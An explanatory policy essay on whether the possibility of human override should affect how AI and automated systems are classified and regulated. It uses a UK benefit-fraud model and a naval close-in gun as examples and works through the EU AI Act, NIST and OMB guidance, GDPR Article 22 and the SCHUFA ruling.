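# Should the Possibility of Human Override Change How an AI System Is Classified and Governed?

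## What a human override is and the ways a rule can treat it

A human override occurs when a person rejects, changes, reverses or stops what an automated system has recommended or begun. Examples include a doctor disregarding a diagnosis that software suggests and a controller halting a driverless train. Many systems that can do serious harm allow overrides, and lawmakers have had to decide how much that should matter. Some rules put a system in a different legal category, with fewer obligations, if a human can override it. Others require the override but don't change the system's category.

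### A benefit check and a ship's gun

In Britain, people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover their bills. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to screen these requests for fraud. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the DWP's public description of the tool, presents it as a classifier, a program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones. The model gives each claimant a risk score and flags those above a threshold for staff, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. An employee then reviews the flagged request and approves or declines it, so the model does not refuse anyone by itself. In 2024–25, the DWP made 1.4 million advances to new claimants, worth £0.8 billion in total, or about £570 each.

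The other example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun that serves as a warship's last defence against incoming missiles. According to the US Navy's *MK 15*, a fact file on the weapon, the gun can search for a target, detect it, evaluate it, track it, fire on it and judge whether it has destroyed it without help. In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, written for a Navy research centre, Kunstmann (2025) says such guns exist to give automated responses that "exceed human reaction times". In automatic mode the gun fires without an order from the crew, but they can stop it.

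The two arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the caseworker does nothing, the request stays in a queue without being refused. This is approval, where the system doesn't act until a person agrees. If the gun crew does nothing, the gun fires. This is supervision, where the system acts unless a person intervenes. Much of the literature calls approval "human in the loop" and supervision "human on the loop", but writers use the phrases loosely. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) applies "human in the loop" to any active involvement in which people guide or correct a system's outputs in real time, and Counsel applies it to any algorithmic decision with some human input. Neither usage specifies whether the system waits for the person before acting.

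The Phalanx also has a manual mode, in which it identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator pulls the trigger. The same gun can therefore run under human approval or human supervision, depending on its mode.

### Refusing, vetoing, stopping and reversing

When a system needs approval before it acts, a person overrides it by withholding that approval. This is the most comfortable position for the reviewer, because they lose nothing by waiting and the system has not yet acted on its mistake.

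A person with a veto has to use it before the system acts. Suppose the DWP changed its procedure so that the office automatically refused a flagged request after two days unless a caseworker objected. The caseworker would have the same information and authority as before, but a backlog would now lead the office to refuse requests nobody had read, instead of just making people wait. The gun crew can use its veto only between the moment the gun settles on a target and its first round, which is a very short time when a missile is seconds away.

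Once the action has begun, the person can only stop it. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*, which summarises work by the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, says that the human supervising a weapon can stop future firing. Rounds already in the air cannot be recalled. The Navy lists the Phalanx's rate of fire against missiles and aircraft as 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. A sailor who needs two seconds to see a mistake and hit the switch stops the gun after it has fired 150 rounds. After about 21 seconds of continuous fire, the switch makes no difference because the 1,550-round magazine is empty.

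Reversal comes afterwards. The benefit office can pay an advance that it wrongly refused, but no one can undo a burst of cannon fire. The claimant, though, needed the money for bills due before the first regular payment, so receiving it three weeks late does not put them in the position they would have been in had it arrived on time.

Real systems mix these forms, sometimes within a single case. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023), a diagram of the department's machine-learning checks, shows payment pausing while a person reviews a high-scoring claim. The pause takes effect before any human decision, while a refusal requires one. A caseworker who rejects the flag therefore declines to approve the refusal and reverses the pause, but the claimant has still gone without money during the review. The diagram also shows the outcome of each review going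 back into the algorithm, so a caseworker who wrongly confirms a flag harms the claimant and adds an error to the data from which the model learns to score later claims.

### The ten-level scale

Engineers have had a vocabulary for these differences since the 1970s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels of automation for remotely controlling underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They range from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides and acts and ignores the person. Almost everyone now cites a condensed version, which *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reprints to criticise it. The change from consent to veto falls between levels 5 and 6. The right-hand column below adds what each level implies for a person who does nothing.

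| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The action has already happened |

The DWP's refusals belong at level 5, while its pauses look more like level 7. The gun in automatic mode is at level 6 if the crew has time to hold its fire and at level 7 if not. Its level therefore depends on the speed of the missile as much as on the design of the gun.

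The condensed version also weakened the promise about time. In the 1978 table, as Johnson and colleagues reproduce it, the computer at level 6 informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". In the popular version, the human gets a "restricted time to veto", which could be half a second, too short to look, think and act.

Johnson and colleagues raise several objections to the scale. One that matters a good deal for anyone writing a law around it is that the scale leaves out stopping. Level 6 implies that somebody is watching and could halt the machine, but the original list of human and computer functions, which includes requesting, approving and starting an action, has no stop function.

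The other concerns the size of the task. Sheridan and Verplank meant their levels to describe "a single elemental decisive step", but later writers applied them to whole jobs. Johnson and colleagues point out that almost any machine is fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. No human takes part when the fraud model scores a request, but a human always takes part in refusing an advance. Whether the DWP runs an automated system or a decision aid therefore depends on which step one asks about, and an agency that prefers one answer can choose the step that gives it.

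### Classification, duties and four treatments of override

Classification determines which legal category a system belongs to, and so which duties apply to it. Duties are things that the people who make or use the system must do, such as test it, keep records, tell those affected and train the staff. A rule can require a human override as one of these duties, or it can use the presence of an override to decide how the system is classified. Suppose a statute puts all fraud-screening tools in a "high-risk" category and requires testing, records and a caseworker with power to reject flags. An agency that hires the caseworker must still test the tool and keep records. If the high-risk category instead covered only tools that work without such a caseworker, an agency that hired one would not have to do either.

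Existing rules treat override in four ways, and one can tell them apart by asking what would change if the override disappeared.

Under some laws, removing the human override would breach a requirement but would not change how the system is classified. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of systems that it already classifies as high-risk, and it bases that classification on intended purpose, meaning the use the provider declares. Kandikatla and Radeljić similarly propose that an organisation assess the risk first and then choose the form of oversight to match, with supervision for low-risk systems and approval where a wrong output could do more damage. Their proposal is sensible for clinical trials and loan applications, but it does not fit the ship's gun, which is highly dangerous yet runs under supervision because approval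 would come too late.

Other rules exclude a system because a human can override it, so removing the person would bring the system under the rule. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the British law-reform charity JUSTICE, gives the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) as an example. The special protections in Article 22 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation, in the version then in force, covered only "solely automated" decisions, and the DWP made none. An organisation could try to avoid such a rule by hiring someone to click "agree". Lawyers try to prevent this with the standard of meaningful human involvement, which sets how much a person must contribute before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

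A third kind of rule keeps the system in its category but relaxes the procedure it must go through. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself as autonomous even if an operator can override it. It exempts certain defensive weapons with such an override, which it terms operator-supervised autonomous weapons, from the senior review that autonomous weapons otherwise need. If operators could not intervene, these weapons would still be classified as autonomous but would lose the exemption.

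A rule can also make the absence of an override part of the definition of a banned category. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recalls that the United Nations set out to prohibit "fully autonomous" weapons by treaty by 2026, and China has proposed a definition of the banned weapons that includes the impossibility of stopping them. The scope of such a ban depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Another Just Security article notes that people often reserve the term for machines in which humans are unable to intervene. Under that meaning, the Phalanx is lawful because its crew can stop it. If the term instead means that the weapon does not need a human, which is closer to the Pentagon's usage, the ban covers the Phalanx even though its crew can stop it.

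How a rule treats human override affects who pays for testing and paperwork, whether any outsider examines the system before people get hurt, and who is liable afterwards.

### Nominal and effective override

All four treatments refer to an override, but overrides vary greatly in how much they do. A nominal override exists on paper or on the screen, whether or not anyone could or would use it in time. An effective override catches and corrects a substantial share of the system's harmful errors in practice. In its fairness assessment of the Advances model, the Department for Work and Pensions takes into account the safeguards around the model's design, development and operation. A caseworker's review of flagged requests should count as one of these safeguards only if the override is effective, because a merely nominal one does not protect claimants.

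An override can be nominal because the person has too little time, as with the sailor and the 150 rounds. It can also be nominal because the person lacks information or authority, as when a caseworker sees a red flag with no reasons attached, or needs a manager's signature to reject it. A third cause is the person's habits of mind. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. A caseworker wrongly follows the output if they decline a request because of the score when the documents in the file are in order. A gun crew misses what the system failed to flag if they trust a clear display while a lookout is reporting a missile.

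Errors of omission are harder to correct than the definition suggests. The caseworker reviews only what the model flags, so even a diligent caseworker won't find a fraudulent request with a low score. Johnson and colleagues argue more generally that when a machine selects the options a person sees, and the person has no other way of learning what the options were, it is unclear who holds the power.

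Most agencies could count the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that people reject or change, but the rate alone is a poor guide to how well people correct the system's mistakes. Suppose a model flags 1,000 requests, of which 100 are honest. One caseworker rejects 50 flags, all of them on honest requests. Another, tired or indifferent, rejects 50 more or less at random, so about 5 are on honest requests and the other 45 let bad requests through. Both have an override rate of 5 per cent, but the first has corrected half of the wrongful flags, while the second has corrected about a twentieth and made about 45 new mistakes. A very low rate is also ambiguous. An office that rejects two flags in a hundred may have an excellent model or inattentive staff, and a regulator who has only that figure cannot tell which.

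## How the EU AI Act and US federal guidance treat override

The EU AI Act puts systems on its high-risk list according to their purpose, without assessing how well people can override them. Human override is then one of the requirements for high-risk systems. US federal guidance takes much the same approach. Under both, however, classification can also depend on how much a system influences the final decision, which depends partly on the people who receive its output.

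### Classification by purpose

A system can become high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if an outside body has to assess the product before it goes on sale. Article 6(2) covers only the specific uses that Annex III lists within eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democracy. The employment entry, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reprints from the amended Act, includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, with no exception for software whose rankings a recruiter may ignore.

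Paragraph 70 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, addresses human override almost directly. Whether a system falls under Article 6(2) depends only on whether its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. Human involvement cannot change that purpose, so in the Commission's words "it has no effect on the classification".

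A provider can't determine a system's intended purpose through a label alone. The Act defines intended purpose as the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider describes across its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The European Commission explains that a company that advertises a general tool with examples from recruitment can't remove recruitment from the tool's intended purpose by excluding it in the terms of service. The provider must also classify the system before it reaches the market.

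That timing is a good practical reason for leaving override out. Before release, no caseworkers are using the tool, so there is no record of what they reject. A rule that gave credit for effective override would have to rely on the provider's forecast of how people in another organisation will behave.

The possibility of override also makes no difference under the product route. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 narrowed what counts as a safety component, so AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer qualifies. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still does, and the text makes no exception for cases where an operator could step in.

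### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The provider of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, from an online edition of the amended Act, lists five abilities the system must give its overseers. Three of them concern understanding. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies, to interpret its output correctly, and to remain aware of automation bias.

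The other two requirements are overrides. Under Article 14(4)(d), overseers must be able to decide against using the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under Article 14(4)(e), they must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act includes the stop function that Sheridan and Verplank's list left out. The safe state is less obvious for a fraud model than for a robot arm, because a benefit agency that switches the model off still has to choose whether to pay unscreened claims or hold them all.

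All five abilities are qualified by "as appropriate and proportionate", and they describe what a person is enabled to do. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors people must catch. A provider could supply a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a working reject button, and still sell a system whose users almost never correct it. A regulator would have some grounds to object because Article 14's first paragraph requires effective oversight, but without a measure of effectiveness, the two could argue at length over whether the system complies.

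Technical standards are supposed to help, because the Act presumes that a system built to a harmonised standard complies with the matching requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, they had by then published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Providers therefore do not yet have an official benchmark for how much oversight is enough.

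Under the EU AI Act, the provider supplies the means of override, and the organisation using the system (the deployer) chooses who will exercise it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. These requirements address several of the reasons an override can exist only in name. For example, a caseworker who needs a manager's signature to reject a flag arguably lacks authority, and one who has never learned what the score means lacks training.

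The list of what overseers must have doesn't include time. An agency could train its caseworkers, give them full authority and then assign each of them 200 flagged claims a day. A regulator might argue that the agency doesn't provide the necessary support, or that its oversight isn't commensurate with the risk, as Article 14(3) requires. But Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and an understaffed agency would cite it.

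Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If those logs record both what the model recommended and what the caseworker did, an inspector could calculate the override rate and review a sample of cases.

### Two people for a biometric match

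The Act requires more human oversight when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, for example by comparing a face on a camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may take no action on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it, so the human role is approval in the strict sense.

A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 out of every 100 false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4 of the 100, but if the second reviewer simply follows the first, both will confirm all 20. Real pairs probably fall in between, since both reviewers are looking at the same two similar faces. The word "separately" is therefore important, because an office that shows the second reviewer the first one's verdict loses much of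 the benefit.

Requiring a second reviewer to confirm each match also increases the number of genuine matches rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of genuine matches, two independent reviewers will together reject 19 per cent. That loss may be reasonable before a security guard detains somebody, but serious in a search for a missing child.

The rule also has a large exception: it does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers two-person verification disproportionate. In these settings, a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. Police still face a weaker limit when they search recorded material, because Article 26(10) forbids any decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. One officer reviewing the match and agreeing with it might satisfy that limit.

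### The exemption for minor tasks

Annex III is broad, and some software used in a listed area does very little. Article 6(3) lets a provider take such a system out of the high-risk category if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without "proper human review".
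- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The provider judges for itself whether an exception applies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and market surveillance authorities can review that judgment and impose penalties. The European Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A provider cannot split a scoring tool into several modules to qualify for an exception, because the Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influences a decision.

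Under paragraph 71, the type and degree of human involvement count at this stage only as evidence that a task is narrow, is preparatory or merely improves finished work. The Commission rules out exempting a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

The Commission counts sorting school applications by the grade applied for as a narrow task, along with flagging incomplete forms so that the office can return them. It excludes scoring and ranking because a score involves a judgement about what matters. It also interprets improvement narrowly. Software may point out contradictions in an official's finished decision, but proposing a substantially different outcome goes beyond improving the work.

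Pattern detection can have more influence. Suppose an office has completed a batch of eligibility checks, and software then picks out those that differ from earlier decisions in similar cases. The software may prompt an official to change a result, but only after a "proper" review, which means one that is "meaningful and comprehensive". The official must consider the software's finding together with the elements that went into the original assessment. The system must explain the discrepancy, because a flag alone would not give the reviewer enough information.

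Much of the protection in this arrangement comes from having a person examine the case and reach a view before the software assesses it. The reviewer then has two assessments to compare. In fraud screening, the score comes first, so there is no independent human view to compare it with, and the caseworker has to form one with the score already on the screen.

That difference helps explain the Commission's treatment of preparatory tasks. Indexing files, searching them, linking records and giving an official the relevant legal provisions can all be preparatory. The Commission excludes systems that produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case because it considers that such an output plays a decisive role in the assessment, even if a person makes the final decision.

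The Commission's approach amounts to presuming that advice about a particular case will sway the person who receives it, although "decisive" is a strong word for a recommendation that someone is free to reject. The presumption will be wrong about some systems. Staff in some offices surely disregard most of what the software suggests, and the approach makes no allowance for their provider. But the alternative would be to let each provider predict, before selling anything, that its customers' staff will use their own judgment.

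### Where human review changes the result after all

The position in paragraph 70 is harder to maintain under the Article 6(3) exemption, which applies to systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Whether an output influences a decision depends on the person as well as the software. The same summary of a medical file might determine the decision of a clerk with two minutes to spare but make no difference to one who reads the whole file first.

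The Commission's own examples from benefits offices show the difficulty. A case handler takes part in all six of the following.

| What the system does | What the case handler does | Result in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Flags applications for signs of fraud | Assesses whether a flagged claim is fraudulent | High-risk |
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit, and how much | Receives the recommendation | High-risk |
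| Answers legal questions about a particular claim | Decides, and remains responsible | High-risk |
| Answers factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Must review the information | Exempt |
| Summarises medical reports | Must review the relevant information in the reports | Exempt |
| Transcribes and summarises an interview | Is present and can check the summary | Exempt |

The first three rows follow from paragraph 70, since the system is high-risk even though a person makes or reviews the decision. In the last three, the Commission relies partly on how modest the task is and partly on the case handler's review. It exempts the medical summariser because the tool only summarises and because the case handler "must review the relevant information" before deciding. If the case handler stopped reviewing that information, the second reason would no longer hold.

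One can partly reconcile the two positions. Intended purpose includes the conditions of use, so a provider who specifies that a case handler will read the reports is describing what the summary is for. On this view, the case handler's review is evidence about the task, as paragraph 71 allows. This interpretation fits translation software well, since the Commission exempts it without mentioning any check by the case handler.

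Human review works less well for summaries. A summary can leave out the one sentence in a consultant's letter that would have won the claim, and someone who reads only the summary cannot tell. The review protects the claimant only if the case handler goes back to the reports, which is the work the software was meant to save. The provider can require the review in its instructions, but the office has a strong incentive to skip it.

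Pattern detection presents a more direct conflict, because the Act itself requires proper human review in that case. Software that changed completed assessments without such a review would not meet the condition. Paragraph 71 omits this case from its list of the ways human involvement can matter. The legislature therefore chose to make human involvement affect classification in at least one situation.

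The exemption also removes the duties that would make the review dependable, because Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to exempt systems. The office using the medical summariser therefore does not have to give its case handlers the authority, training or support for checking summaries that Article 26 would otherwise require, although the exemption depends partly on those checks. A general duty to support staff's AI literacy remains, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending regulation, makes clear that this duty does not require anyone to guarantee a particular level of knowledge.

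The Commission could improve the final text by deciding these examples on the task alone. If transcription is harmless enough to exempt, it should be exempt whether or not the draft's example includes a diligent case handler. If it is safe only because somebody checks it, the provider is relying on human override to avoid the high-risk category, which paragraph 71 was meant to prevent.

### Override when the Commission changes the list

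Human override can also affect which uses the Act lists in Annex III. The Commission may add, change or remove uses, and Article 7(2) sets out the criteria it must take into account. These include how autonomously a system acts and "the possibility for a human to override" potentially harmful decisions or recommendations. The Commission could treat the absence of any override as a reason to add a use, and a well-established override as a reason to remove one.

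This doesn't contradict paragraph 70. A provider still can't argue that its own recruitment tool is safe because a manager may reject the ranking. But it could join other providers in asking the Commission to reconsider the entry, on the grounds that managers across the industry do reject rankings. The providers could support that argument with evidence from systems already in use, which a single provider doesn't have when it classifies a new product.

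The criterion refers only to the possibility of override, so an override that exists only in name satisfies it. Other criteria partly correct for this. The Commission must consider harm that has already occurred, and how far the people affected depend on the outcome or have less power than the deployer. It must also consider whether an outcome is easy to reverse. Under the Act, outcomes that adversely affect health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. A benefit agency that eventually repays a wrongly refused claimant could not rely on the repayment to show that the harm was minor.

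### The benefit-screening tool under the Act

The Act does not govern how a British department treats British claimants, but an EU country could easily run a tool like the DWP's model for screening Universal Credit advances. The model would count as an AI system because it learns from past cases, and a public authority would be using it on individuals. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Commission's examples of these benefits include unemployment and minimum income payments, and an advance is an early instalment of that kind of support.

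Annex III's exception for detecting financial fraud would not cover the agency's model, because it belongs to the entry on credit scoring and does not extend to public benefits. The draft guidelines also give an example very close to the DWP's arrangement, in which software flags applications and a case handler then decides whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission classifies that software as high-risk because the flag determines whether an application faces scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal. A pause in a claimant's payments during review would therefore count, even if the caseworker clears the claim the next day.

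The system meets none of the conditions for exemption. A risk score is a judgement, so the task is not narrow and procedural. No human assessment comes before the score, so the system is neither improving completed human work nor detecting patterns in earlier human decisions. The task isn't preparatory either, because the output evaluates a particular claimant.

Even if one of the conditions had applied, the agency's system would still be high-risk, because the Act makes no exception for Annex III systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as reliability, behaviour or economic situation. Predicting from someone's records whether their request is fraudulent is a clear example.

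The agency could take the tool out of the high-risk category only by changing what the software does, for instance by limiting it to spotting forms with missing pages. The tool would still be high-risk if the agency assigned two caseworkers to every flag or published figures showing that its staff correct most of the model's mistakes. Removing the caseworkers would not change the category either, but it would breach the oversight duty and could trigger the separate data-protection rules on solely automated decisions.

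### When the rules take effect

No provider or deployer has to comply with Article 14 or Article 26 yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the Commission, existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

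The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. However, it allows the Commission to limit how far several requirements, including Article 14, apply to a regulated product when the law on that product already gives equivalent or better protection. The oversight rules for some machines may therefore end up in sector legislation.

The guidelines are still a draft. The Act required the Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, but it did not publish a draft until 19 May. The consultation ran until 23 July (Osborne Clarke, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court could read "materially influencing" more literally than the Commission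 does and examine what happens in practice.

### NIST's framework and its older autonomy scale

The United States has no general statute comparable to the AI Act. Its best-known federal guidance is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework is voluntary and has no high-risk category. Each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate.

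Override is a recommended practice in the framework. Under MAP 3.5, an organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight. Under MANAGE 2.4, it sets up mechanisms and assigns responsibility for superseding, disengaging or deactivating a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use.

These recommendations cover different kinds of override. A caseworker who rejects a flag corrects one output and leaves the model running. A manager who deactivates the model deals with a fault that may have affected thousands of claims, including some that no caseworker questioned. An agency could be good at correcting individual outputs and still have nobody responsible for deactivating the model. The word "assesses" in MAP 3.5 is also valuable, because an organisation that follows it has to examine its oversight process as well as describe it.

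In Appendix C of the framework, NIST describes arrangements between people and AI systems that range from fully manual to fully autonomous. It says some systems, such as those that improve video compression, may not need human oversight. NIST does not treat the presence of a person as proof of lower risk, and it warns that an AI system can amplify human biases, so that the two together sometimes make worse decisions than either would alone.

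An earlier NIST project, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems* (ALFUS), did use human involvement to grade machines. It came from a working group that NIST organised in 2003 to give makers and buyers of robotic vehicles a common vocabulary. ALFUS assesses a vehicle on the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from humans. A robot that crosses rough ground with little operator help ranks higher than one that needs constant steering across a car park.

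Under ALFUS, human involvement changes a system's grade, but the grade describes capability, carries no legal duties, and is a poor guide to danger. A remotely controlled vehicle carrying explosives has little autonomy but can kill people, while a robot that maps an empty warehouse may be highly autonomous and almost harmless. ALFUS also considers how much the machine relies on its operator. An emergency switch that nobody touches during a mission has little bearing on that, though it could matter enormously to a safety regulator.

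NIST's later work has not turned override into a legal category. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for revising the risk framework, but the changes it specified were the removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for comments on the security of AI agents, systems that carry out sequences of actions with limited supervision, and included a question about ways to undo an agent's unwanted actions. The question is sensible because an agent can take dozens of steps before anyone checks them, and requiring approval for each step would defeat the purpose of using it.

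### High-impact AI in US agencies

Federal agencies face firmer rules for their own use of AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for the executive branch, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It creates a category of "high-impact" AI for systems whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

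OMB treats override much as the Commission does in paragraph 70. An agency can find that a use is high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. Human oversight is one of the minimum practices for high-impact systems, along with testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, operator training and a way for affected people to appeal. The memorandum does not bind private companies in their own business, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in some circumstances.

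The phrase "principal basis" again requires a judgment about how much a system's output influences a decision, and it requires more influence than the AI Act does. A score that changes the outcome in a few close cases materially influences those decisions, but an agency could plausibly say that the documents in the file were their principal basis. That argument becomes easier to make as the caseworker considers more evidence. Human involvement can therefore still help keep a system out of the high-impact category, despite OMB's statement about oversight.

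If a US agency used the benefit-screening model, the answer could again depend on which step the agency examined. The score is the principal basis for pausing a payment, but the agency could argue that a refusal rests on the caseworker's own investigation. If it assessed only the refusal, it would leave out the decision to pause, which its staff control least.

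## Laws in which a human reviewer or driver changes the category

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, having a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Some laws on data protection and medical software do allow a similar exemption, and a company once claimed one under California's rules on self-driving cars. In these cases, an organisation avoids a set of duties because a person reviews the output, could review it, or watches the road. The laws differ considerably in what that person has to do.

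### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

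A lender that refuses applicants by algorithm alone therefore needs one of those three grounds. If a loan officer takes part in every refusal, Article 22 no longer applies, although the rest of the GDPR still applies to the data. A literal reading of "solely" would let the lender avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click a button. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a case note from a London barristers' chambers, describes the word as a long-standing concern.

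The EU's data protection regulators rejected the literal reading in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. The guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the computer's result without really influencing it does not count. British advice is similar. *Humans in the lead* (2026), from London's public-sector technology office, LOTI, and the law firm Shoosmiths, requires more than a "token gesture" and adds that the review should be timely.

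Under the regulators' test, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change a decision and must also consider the data each time. Suppose a loan officer with twenty years' experience and unrestricted power to approve loans confirms 80 refusals without opening the files. She could have changed all 80, but the decisions remain solely automated because she did not consider the data. An inspector who saw only her job description would wrongly conclude that they were not solely automated.

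### When a credit score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit information agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks. After a bank refused OQ a loan, OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had produced the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but would not disclose the weighting, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

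If the Court had accepted that argument, Article 22 would have covered neither company. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, but its calculation would not have counted as a decision. The bank's refusal was a decision, but an employee was involved in it. The Court saw that this would leave a gap in people's protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA could decline to explain the score because it had not refused the loan.

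The Court therefore treated the score as the decision. The key condition, as reprinted by Michalsons, a South African law firm, is that the third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases", a phrase Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes from the judgment. The score fell under Article 22 even though the bank's employees could have lent to OQ anyway.

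The classification of SCHUFA's work therefore depends on its customers. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while another reads such applicants' files and lends to 40 of every 100. The same calculation is an automated decision for the first bank's applicants but probably not for the second's. SCHUFA can't distinguish the two groups using only its own records, so it needs to know how each bank uses the score.

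The Court did not define "strongly", and a high refusal rate doesn't show that staff rely on the score. Staff at the first bank may follow the score blindly, or they may read every file and find that the score was right about 98 of them. The Court did not have to choose between these explanations because, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, it relied on the referring court's description of what banks do. A later court could compare applicants with nearly identical incomes and debts whose scores fall just above and just below the bank's threshold. If the bank refuses 20 per cent of those just above it and 95 per cent of those just below, the score is determining the outcome.

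The CJEU sent the case back to the German court to decide whether a national law authorised credit scoring, so the ruling did not itself ban the practice. But it made evidence of how people use an output relevant to that output's legal category. By contrast, the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act presume that a recommendation about a particular case will sway the person who receives it.

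### The proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would have replaced the individual's right with a statement that organisations may make solely automated decisions on any of the three grounds. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), it welcomed signs that the member states were dropping the change. The Council of the EU's later compromise text of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the individual's right.

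Both versions keep the word "solely", so neither would change how much a reviewer has to contribute, but they address when an organisation can do without one. A rejected applicant can currently argue that automation was not necessary for the contract, because an employee could have made the same decision. But the introduction to the May text states that the availability of a human "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing". A lender that could rely on this would have less reason to keep a loan officer merely for appearance, because it could automate the refusal openly and offer the safeguards.

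None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks cannot start until the European Parliament has adopted its own position (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Parliament will probably do so in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

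### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

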